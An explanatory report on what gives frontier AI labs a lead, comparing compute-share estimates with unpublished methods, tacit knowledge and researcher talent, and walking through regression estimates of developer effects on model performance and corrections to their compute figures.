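# Secret Methods, Tacit Knowledge and Researcher Talent as Sources of AI Lead

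## Compute share and the other sources of an AI lead

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Outsiders estimating a lab's lead usually start from its computing hardware, which is expensive, bulky and hard to hide. But a lab can also be ahead because its researchers know how to do something that researchers elsewhere don't. Outsiders can't detect that kind of advantage from electricity use or chip makers' accounts, so they need other evidence.

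### How analysts count compute

Training an AI model means showing it examples and adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, and increasing it has been the main way to make models more capable. The chips used for training are also used for experiments before a big training run and for running the finished model for customers afterwards, which is called inference. Analysts therefore look at all of a lab's chips. A lab's compute share is the fraction of the computing power used for AI that the lab controls.

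Labs rarely say which chips they have, so Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers data on the AI industry, expresses every fleet as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the number an H100 can perform, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

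OpenAI's computing capacity is the easiest to estimate because the company disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that power into a number of chips. Epoch's researchers assume that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chip generations that Nvidia was selling, with a lag of about a quarter for installation. They divide the power by what each type of server draws, convert the result to H100s, and repeat the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain steps. The median is 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A second estimate, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, is similar at 1.64 million.

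Anthropic's capacity is harder to estimate. The main evidence is a memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Late growth or cheaper chips could explain the mismatch. OpenAI may also have slanted its estimate of a competitor, and Epoch AI widens its error range accordingly.

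Calculating each lab's share of compute also requires a world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of those were running, or 12 million if installation takes two quarters instead of one. Dividing the lab estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by each of these totals gives the following shares.

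| Lab | Compute in use, end of 2025 (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share if 16 million were running | Share if 12 million were running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
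| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |

These are shares of compute use, and shares of ownership are quite different. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but its cloud business uses around half of that, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. The figures also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

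Despite this uncertainty, there are decent reasons to treat compute share as a sign of power. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship, at the same time. Capacity like that costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build, so rivals can't copy it the way they might copy a method they heard about in conversation.

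### What the count leaves out

A count of a lab's chips leaves out its unpublished methods, which matter more now that labs publish less. It also leaves out tacit knowledge, which is skill that people use but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot, and the researchers themselves, who carry both kinds of knowledge and may find the next method. At a 2025 workshop held by RAND, an American policy research organisation, security and AI experts said that some of the field's most important techniques could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

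Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, the RAND report that came out of that workshop, offer the most careful definition of the thing a lab might be hiding. An algorithmic insight is a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. They sort insights by the stage at which a lab applies them:

- Training insights improve the model before or during its main training. The transformer, a network design from 2017, lets a model process all the words of a passage in parallel instead of one after another, and this suits modern chips.
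- Post-training insights improve a model after that, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and further training pushes it towards the ones they prefer.
- Inference insights make a finished model cheaper, faster or better in use. In speculative decoding a small model drafts the text and a large one checks it, so the answer arrives sooner.

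All three examples are now public, so they give nobody a lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what would have happened if an adversary had obtained human-feedback training before its inventors described it. The adversary would not have gained a finished model, as it would by stealing a model's parameters, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

The definition excludes chips, raw datasets and trained models, but includes new ways of cleaning or selecting data. This inclusion matters because a lab's secret could be a method for selecting training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the recent gain in efficiency may have come from better data, and comparatively little from new algorithms.

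Methods, tacit knowledge and people also overlap. The same training recipe can exist at once in code, in an internal document and in its developers' know-how. An analyst who treats a lab's secret recipe and the talent of the team that wrote it as separate advantages may be counting one advantage twice.

### Effective compute

Analysts need a common scale to compare a lab that has better methods with one that has more chips. One such scale is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If a lab's methods are three times as efficient as its rival's, its 10 units of physical compute match the rival's 30. Comparing only their hardware would make the first lab look a third as strong.

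The multiplier can also be expressed as a length of time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods have increased effective compute about threefold each year, while the training compute behind frontier models has grown about fivefold. The combined gain is roughly fifteenfold a year. At that pace, a rival closes a threefold gap in about five months (log 3 / log 15 ≈ 0.41 years). If its training compute stopped growing and only its methods improved, it would need a full year.

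The threefold figure is uncertain. Epoch AI reports that published estimates of yearly progress in methods and data range from about 1.1 times to 300 times. Its own best guess is 10 times, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. A threefold advantage is worth about 19 months of that progress at 2 times a year, but only a little over three months at 50 times.

A method's efficiency also depends on the scale at which it is used. In an experiment Epoch describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older network design, the LSTM, in training runs of 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that size. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports a similar split in tests on small models. Some techniques helped at every size tested, with a combined gain of up to 3.5 times, while others made the smallest models worse and only matched the baseline as the models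 grew. Frontier training runs are vastly larger than any of these tests, so the exact multipliers shouldn't be applied to them. But if the pattern holds at that scale, some secrets are most valuable to labs that already have a lot of hardware, and multiplying a chip count by a single efficiency figure gives only a first approximation.

### Three ways of being ahead

AI analysts measure a lab's lead in months, as the time a rival needs to reach the leader's current capability. But people use "ahead" in at least three senses, and evidence that a lab is ahead in one sense is often poor evidence that it is ahead in another.

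The most obvious kind of AI lead is a better released model. Anyone can test released models, so estimates of this lead are fairly good. In October 2026, for example, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

A lab may also lead because it has a better model that it has not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies hold models far more powerful than anything they sell. There is public evidence too. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Staff at both labs are debating whether to keep future frontier models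 for internal use only, and OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. If labs hold models back for different lengths of time, a ranking of released models partly reflects how cautious each lab is.

A lab can also have a faster rate of improvement while its current model is still weaker. Suppose a lab is twelve months of ordinary progress behind the leader and starts to move at double speed. It will reach the leader's present level in six months. If it keeps up that speed and the leader continues at the ordinary pace, it will catch up with the leader twelve months after it sped up.

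The best evidence on such a change comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its staff spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. They are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and they tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included.

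Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that Anthropic thinks it knows things its rivals would find useful, although companies have reasons to keep even modest advantages secret.

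Anthropic may also have sped up because it was catching up with OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, running notes begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling of pace that year, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic was late to get the full benefit of a kind of training that OpenAI already had. If so, the acceleration is real and compute still does not explain it, but a speedup relative to Anthropic's own past does not show that it has a secret OpenAI lacks.

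### The analyst's task

Assessing an AI lead means working out whether a lab is further ahead than its compute predicts, and if so by how much, from what source, and for how long. Even the first question is hard to answer. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that Google DeepMind looked behind OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding, where a model carries out programming work by itself. Yet by Epoch's median estimates, DeepMind had used a third more compute than Anthropic a few months earlier. Anthropic may have had better methods, but the compute estimates may also have been off, since their ranges overlap heavily, or DeepMind may have used its chips for other things. Coding is also only one skill among many, so a lead in it doesn't establish a lead overall.

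Several kinds of people do this work, with unequal access. Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute test models, some of them before release. Among research groups, Epoch works mostly from public disclosures, press reports and power figures, while METR has more access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rivals also study one another, as the OpenAI memo shows. Its readers were investors, who have to decide whether a lab's advantage will last long enough to pay for its data centres. Rivals may know the most about what is technically plausible, but they also have the clearest motive to slant their conclusions.

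The usual warning signs would not reveal a hidden lead, which is a problem for people who worry about AI concentrating power in a few hands. At the end of 2025, no lab used more than about 15% of the world's AI compute, which looks like a contested field. If Anthropic's methods had been three times as efficient as everyone else's, its 1.19 million H100-equivalents would have done the work of 3.6 million, twice OpenAI's total, but compute shares would have been the same. If Anthropic had also kept its best model internal, customers and competitors would have had little evidence of the lead.

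Rules that count compute can also miss some of the compute a model depends on. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Current policies typically count only the compute used to train the second model.

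Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a training recipe is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, so a tiny lab with a brilliant idea is unlikely to dominate the industry by itself. The worrying case is a lab that has both a large share of the world's compute and methods that nobody else has found. How worrying this is depends a good deal on how long those methods stay valuable. The same researchers say some insights stay valuable for only weeks, while others might do so for years.

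## Why analysts disagree about whether secrets and talent matter

Analysts who accept the same chip counts can still disagree about what a lab's methods are worth. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates R1's training compute at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and speculates that o1 took ten times as much.

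Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use DeepSeek to illustrate how good methods can make up for a shortage of chips. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*) that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was already falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek was simply on that curve. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI said in a January 2026 podcast that other Chinese companies had overtaken DeepSeek in some areas by using techniques it had published, according to TeamDay's summary, *State of AI 2026*.

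These readings rest on three different assumptions: that compute decides who leads, that secrets and people do, or that no lead in methods lasts long enough to matter. An analyst who adopts one has largely decided on an estimate before looking at any particular lab.

### The case that compute decides

Amodei wrote an early version of this argument in 2017 and called it the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), that he still believes it. The hypothesis is that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basics: raw compute, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at larger scales, and enough numerical stability to keep the run from breaking down. Secrets could still matter somewhat on this view, since a method for improving data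 quality is itself an algorithmic insight.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* makes the case in more detail by examining whether a lab with a tenth of the frontier's compute could keep up. Such a gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If a new technique benefits both sides equally, the gap remains tenfold, so the lab with less compute needs something that helps it much more than it helps its rivals.

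A lab with less compute could try to invent better methods. Its limited compute may even help, because it can try a risky design in a small training run, whereas a failed run at the frontier is very expensive. But labs spend most of their compute on experiments, so a richer lab can test more ideas. It can also pay more for researchers. Epoch AI points out that transformer-based language models, scaling laws (formulas that predict how performance improves with compute) and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

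Copying looks more promising, and several labs produced reasoning models within months of o1. But even a lab that learned the method on release day would need to train its own model, which might take three months, and the leader would use that time to move further ahead. Leaders can also copy followers, since OpenAI's researchers can read DeepSeek's papers. And MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that, even with copying, they still have to find out for themselves what works.

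Distillation is the one route that clearly favours the poorer lab, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, they needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and at least a hundred times less on MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI suspects that such narrow tests overstate the benefit and guesses that the saving across a broad range of skills is several-fold. The distilled models also scored lower than R1, which got 71.5% on GPQA, compared with 62.1% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 33.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. A leader can also withhold its best model from would-be copiers. Distillation therefore narrows a tenfold gap but probably doesn't close it.

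In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to think that better methods can widen the gap. An earlier study had estimated that language models needed 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. To find the source of this gain, they took a small modern transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes they tested, including the move away from the older LSTM design, together gave only a 7.9-fold gain at this small scale.

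Their explanation is that most of the historical gain came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale.

The larger of the two was the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM has to compress what it has read into a memory of fixed size, while a transformer can look back at each earlier word directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes. The avoidable part of the error fell as a power of the training compute, *C*, for both designs, but it fell faster for the transformer. Suppose the LSTM's error is proportional to *C*<sup>−a</sup> and the transformer's to *C*<sup>−b</sup>, with *b* larger than *a*. The transformer's efficiency advantage is then proportional to *C*<sup>1−a/b</sup>, which grows with compute. At 2017 levels of training compute, a modern transformer is about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM. At 2023 levels, even an early-style transformer would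 be 352 times as efficient.

The other change was in how to divide training compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model. In 2022 DeepMind researchers, who named their model Chinchilla, found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so four times the compute should go to a model twice as large, trained on twice as much text. Kaplan's team erred partly because it worked with small models. The two rules give similar results at the sizes it tested but diverge at larger ones, and by 2023 the correction gave an improvement of about 3.7 times.

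Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total gain of 3,360 times, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with only 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the gain over the same period might be just 20 times. A university group with a few chips has therefore seen far less progress than a frontier lab, even though both have read the same papers.

The exact figures deserve some caution because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, which makes the 2023 figures long extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment that paired each year's public model recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public dataset. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, better data had improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold. The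 article warns that large models may gain less from carefully chosen data. It also argues that many model innovations were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, a benefit that efficiency figures don't measure.

The leading labs are nowhere near ten times apart in compute, which is a bigger problem for the compute argument. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had an estimated 1.5 times or so as much compute as Anthropic, and a secret method equivalent to three times the compute would more than offset that difference. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule were also public from the start, so Gundlach and colleagues' result shows who benefits most from a method everyone knows, but not how much a lab gains by keeping a method secret.

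People who think compute determines which lab leads can answer that large labs will tend to find such methods first, and that rivals of similar size have the resources to find them too. Epoch AI accepts that reasoning models may have been a rare innovation big enough to offset a tenfold gap in compute, but OpenAI, which invented them, had plenty of compute.

### The case that secrets and people decide

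Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took nearly the opposite view in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that within a few years the labs' breakthroughs would "matter more than a 10x or 100x larger cluster".

Aschenbrenner thought American labs would be years ahead of Chinese ones by default if they could keep their secrets, partly because he estimated that better methods were raising efficiency by half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, each year. At that rate, a lab that made all of the progress itself, shared none of it, and had rivals who found nothing would have a tenfold advantage after two years and a hundredfold one after four. By comparison, he estimated that American export controls on chips would perhaps triple China's compute costs.

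He also expected labs to run out of useful text to train on. After that, extra chips would achieve little without a new kind of training, such as learning by trial and error or from AI-written text. I find this argument more interesting because it concerns methods that no amount of compute can replace. Calling such a method "worth 10x compute" understates its value.

Aschenbrenner noted that labs published nearly everything until about 2022, which would explain why their models were similar. He expected the leading labs to pull further ahead once they stopped publishing. He also thought labs could protect their secrets if they tried, since perhaps only dozens of people need the implementation details of any one breakthrough. Quantitative trading firms keep theirs, although an employee could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation. But he worried that a Chinese lab could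 offer $100 million to someone who had all the secrets in their head.

Amodei thinks that more chips will produce a better model whatever methods a lab has, but he also told the CFR audience that the industry has "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". These beliefs are compatible, because a lab that can save $100 million with a few lines of code still has good reason to hide them.

A stolen method also stays useful for longer than a stolen model. A thief who takes a model's weights, its trained parameters, gets one model that soon falls behind, while a stolen method, like the human-feedback training described earlier, improves every later model too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that the thief can adapt the method to different hardware or sell it to someone with more chips. But the advantage over rivals ends once they find the method too or something better replaces it.

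If good ideas also take little compute to find, researchers may be scarcer than chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure how much compute such ideas take. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training, from Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total compute behind all the models its researchers had trained. He also recorded the speed of their hardware where he could. Developing the transformer took 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, on a single machine with less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

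Barnett then imagined two strict limits. One would cap total operations at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, and the other would cap hardware at eight H100s. About half of the innovations would have been possible under either limit. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and researchers can check that the answer is unchanged without training a whole model. Several of these nine divide work among many chips, though, so they would have been possible under the first limit but not the second.

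The estimate leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work of testing an idea at scale. It also covers only innovations in open-weight models, and closed labs' secrets may have taken more compute to develop. Counting innovations is also a crude measure, because Gundlach and colleagues attribute so much to just two of them, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. Those two fall on opposite sides of Barnett's first limit, with the Chinchilla research taking about 2,600 times as many operations as the transformer paper. Among innovations that needed substantial experiments, the compute involved grew about 2.5-fold a year.

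Having an idea is also different from knowing that it works. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method whose benefits grow with scale may look unremarkable in a small test, so a team with eight H100s could discover the next transformer and discard it. The need for large experiments therefore makes it harder for poorer labs to rediscover a secret. But it doesn't stop an employee from revealing the secret, and it makes a leak more valuable, because a rival who learns which idea passed the expensive tests can skip both the tests and the failures.

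Events since 2024 have only partly borne out Aschenbrenner's predictions. He expected a few American labs to be far ahead of open-weight models within a couple of years, yet in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cyber tasks was only six to seven months behind. He made an exception for leaks, so the small gap could mean either that the secrets were worth less than he thought or that they leaked. The new kind of training he anticipated arrived with reasoning models, but other labs had it within months.

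### The case that methods spread too fast to matter

The most famous statement of this view is a memo by a Google researcher that leaked in May 2023 under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". In business, a moat is a lasting protection against competitors. Hobbyists were improving a leaked Meta model quickly and very cheaply, and the researcher thought they would outcompete the big labs. Open-weight models did stay close to the frontier, but the main challengers were companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which had far more compute than any hobbyist.

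Its current defenders put more weight on people changing jobs. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author who appeared on the same podcast as Lambert, doubts that any company in 2026 will have technology that no other company can get, because researchers move between labs so often. Lyall, in *State of AI in 2026*, reports that both guests think compute, budgets and the ability to execute separate the winners from the rest. The technology analyst Benedict Evans goes further and regards the labs' models as interchangeable commodities. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that the labs have "no moat or defensibility except access to capital". Shayne Longpre, a doctoral researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that open-weight models were about three to six months behind the best closed ones and catching up. Patel suggested to Amodei that AI is "structurally diffusive" because few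 technologies spread as fast as its methods.

Raschka and Evans thus end up close to those who think compute decides who leads, because once everyone knows the same things, the remaining advantages are money and chips. They differ from Aschenbrenner mainly in expecting a lead from secret methods to last months rather than years.

A shrinking gap between models doesn't show that methods have spread. Distillation passes on a model's capabilities without the method used to build it, so a rival might match a leading lab's earlier model without knowing how to build its next one.

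A lead can also outlast each of the secrets behind it, because it depends on all the useful methods that a lab has and its rivals lack at a given moment. Suppose a lab's own discoveries make it three times as efficient each year, and each discovery reaches its rivals after six months. The lab will always be half a year of discoveries ahead, which makes it about 1.7 times as efficient as its rivals (the square root of 3). At tenfold progress a year, Epoch AI's best guess, it would be about 3.2 times as efficient. Either advantage is larger than OpenAI's estimated compute advantage over Anthropic. The real advantage would be smaller, because the calculation assumes that rivals find nothing the leader lacks, but rapid spread alone wouldn't eliminate it.

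Amodei replied to Patel that coding is moving fast but some other parts of AI research are not. Earlier in the conversation, he had predicted that AI would end up like cloud computing, with three or four large companies, because entering the business takes so much money and expertise. A newcomer with $100 billion would still have to learn everything the existing companies have spent years learning to do. Raschka's point about job changes suggests that the newcomer could use some of the money to hire people who already know how. Amodei also allowed that the expertise might spread to everyone if AI models become able to build new models by themselves.

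### Questions that could settle the disagreement

The disagreement depends largely on how much of the difference between models compute can't explain. If one lab's models are consistently better than others trained with the same compute at the same time, the gap is a developer effect, meaning the part of performance associated with who built the model. People who think compute is decisive should expect this effect to be small. A large effect would be evidence against their view, but it wouldn't by itself show that the lab had a secret, since the lab might have bought better data or made fewer mistakes. The disagreement also depends on the baseline used to measure efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to gain 63% in efficiency a year compared with LSTMs and nothing compared with ordinary transformers.

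Analysts also need to know how long secrets last, and the best-known cases may be misleading. Anyone using a reasoning model could see that it worked through a problem before answering, so rivals knew what to look for. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. Outsiders can mostly study only the secrets that got out, so their estimates of how long secrets last on average will probably be too short.

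Finally, analysts disagree about how far skill is tied to particular people. If a method amounts to a few lines of code, a researcher who leaves can take it to a rival, but the original lab still has it, and its lead shrinks because the rival improves. If the skill is tacit, the lab may lose it when the researcher leaves, and the rival may gain little unless it hires the rest of the team.

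## Measuring the capability that compute does not explain

Researchers measure a developer effect by predicting each model's performance from its training compute and release date, then checking whether one company's models consistently perform better than predicted. The technique grew out of work on how fast methods improve across the whole field.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known estimate of progress from better methods. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded each one's size, how much text it was trained on, and how well it predicted the next word in standard passages. They started from a scaling law in which the error falls as the model and its training text grow. They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each word of text count for more by a constant percentage every year,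 and fitted that percentage to the data. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolating that rate produces the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues later tried to explain, although no models in the data directly show a gain that large.

The 2024 study attributed 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and more training text, and 5–40% to better methods. But its equation has no term for the lab, so it assumes that a frontier lab and a university group use compute equally well in any given year. Anson Ho, a joint first author, called this assumption "clearly false" in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI.

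### Adding the developer to the equation

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, supplied the missing term. They gathered 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and compared their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. To estimate a model's training compute, they multiplied its number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text, and then by six. They then fitted this equation:

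ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *a* + *β* log<sub>10</sub>(*C*) + *δ* + *ν* + *ε*

- *y* is the model's score as a fraction, after a correction for random guessing. The left side is the log-odds of that score. A score can't pass 100%, so extra compute adds fewer and fewer percentage points near the top, but it can keep adding equal amounts of log-odds.
- *a* is a constant that sets the starting level.
- *C* is training compute, and *β* is the log-odds gained from each tenfold increase in it.
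- *δ* is shared progress. It has one value for each of three periods of nine to twelve months, and captures whatever made everyone's models better.
- *ν* is the developer effect. Ten major developers each have their own value, which stays the same for all their models. Three groups cover everyone else, and the group of small developers serves as the zero point.
- *ε* is what remains for the individual model.

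The fitted value of *β* is 0.79. A model that scores 50% has log-odds of zero. Ten times the compute raises its log-odds to 0.79, and *e*<sup>0.79</sup> / (1 + *e*<sup>0.79</sup>) is about 0.69, so the score rises to 69%. The same increase would raise a score of 90% to only 95%.

The slope also converts a developer effect into an equivalent multiple of compute. Suppose a company's models score 0.5 higher in log-odds than their compute and release date predict. A small developer could get the same boost by multiplying its compute by *M*, where 0.79 × log<sub>10</sub>(*M*) = 0.5, so *M* is about 4.3. By the same conversion, shared progress between the first and last periods was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5. The estimates from Mertens and colleagues for the ten major developers convert as follows.

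| Developer | Effect (log-odds) | Standard error | Equivalent compute, relative to small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 times |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 60.5 times |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 times |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 times |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 times |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 times |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7 times |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 times |
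| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 times |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 times |

The estimates are least certain for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies an analyst of frontier labs would care about most. To include them, Mertens and colleagues waived their usual entry requirements, which include having more than three models in the data. Even if the slope is exactly right, OpenAI's standard error is consistent with an efficiency anywhere from 0.2 to about 550 times that of a small developer. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic differ by a factor of only 1.2.

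### How much each factor explains

Mertens and colleagues also ask how much of the variation in scores each factor accounts for. The factors overlap, since companies with good methods may also use a lot of compute. Suppose compute alone would explain 40% of the variation, the developer alone 30%, and both together 50%. Counting compute first leaves 10% for the developer, while counting the developer first leaves 20% for compute. A Shapley decomposition, a technique from game theory, averages each factor's share over every possible order, which in this example gives compute 30% and the developer 20%.

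In the real data, compute explains 32% of the variation in capability across all models and 45% among major developers' models. The headline estimate of the share explained by the developer is 14–18%, though it reaches 34% in some samples of major developers' models. Progress shared across developers explains 3–10%. Between a third and a half of the variation is specific to individual models. Even after removing developer effects, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile. A single model that performs better than predicted is therefore weak evidence about the company that built it.

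At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. This figure comes from a separate calculation comparing two models. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, scored 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last, scored 84.6%. That is a rise of 2.5 in the log-odds of the score. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3. The model-specific terms subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 did by Meta's.

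### Why a small share can still mean a large lead

These shares depend on which models are in the sample, so they don't show that methods hardly affect who is ahead. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, so compute could explain a large share of the differences between them. The leading labs are much closer together in compute. OpenAI's estimated 1.5-fold advantage over Anthropic at the end of 2025 would add about 0.14 in log-odds if it all went into training, less than a third of a developer effect of 0.5.

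As a hypothetical example, suppose the training compute in a sample has a standard deviation of one on the log<sub>10</sub> scale, so models typically differ from the average by a factor of ten. Compute's contribution to log-odds then has a standard deviation of 0.79 and a variance of about 0.62. If developer effects have a standard deviation of 0.35, their variance is about 0.12, or 16% of the combined total. Yet two developers picked at random would typically differ by 0.35 × √2, or about 0.5, equivalent to 4.3 times the compute. If they trained models with the same compute in the same period, the developer effect would account for the entire predicted gap between the models.

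The frontier calculation has a similar limitation. It explains why the best model of early 2025 beat the best model of 2023, but an analyst judging a lead needs to know why one lab's model beats a rival's from the same month. The growth in compute over two years does little to explain that gap.

### Mistakes in the compute figures

In the regression, a model whose compute is underestimated looks the same as an efficient one. Developers of large closed models rarely publish parameter or token counts, so Mertens and colleagues took estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, a fairly typical rate, the total would be between 1.2 and 5.7 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Even 100,000 chips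 running at full speed for 165 days would reach only 1.4 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Cutting the GPT-4.5 figure tenfold, with the slope unchanged, would reduce compute's contribution to the frontier gain from 2.9 to 2.1.

Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect figures. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the top model, and compute still contributes the most to the frontier gain, at 1.5 compared with 0.7 for shared progress. But their estimate of V3's training compute, about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, also looks too high. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so its training took roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The formula gives the higher figure if one counts all 671 billion. That figure is also about fifteen times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which DeepSeek built on top of V3.

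This correction matters more than the one for GPT-4.5. With the slope unchanged, compute's contribution falls from 1.5 to about 0.5, below that of shared progress. V3 also becomes 18 times as efficient as it first appeared. The conclusion that compute dominates at the frontier may still be right, but this robustness check supports it much less than it seems to.

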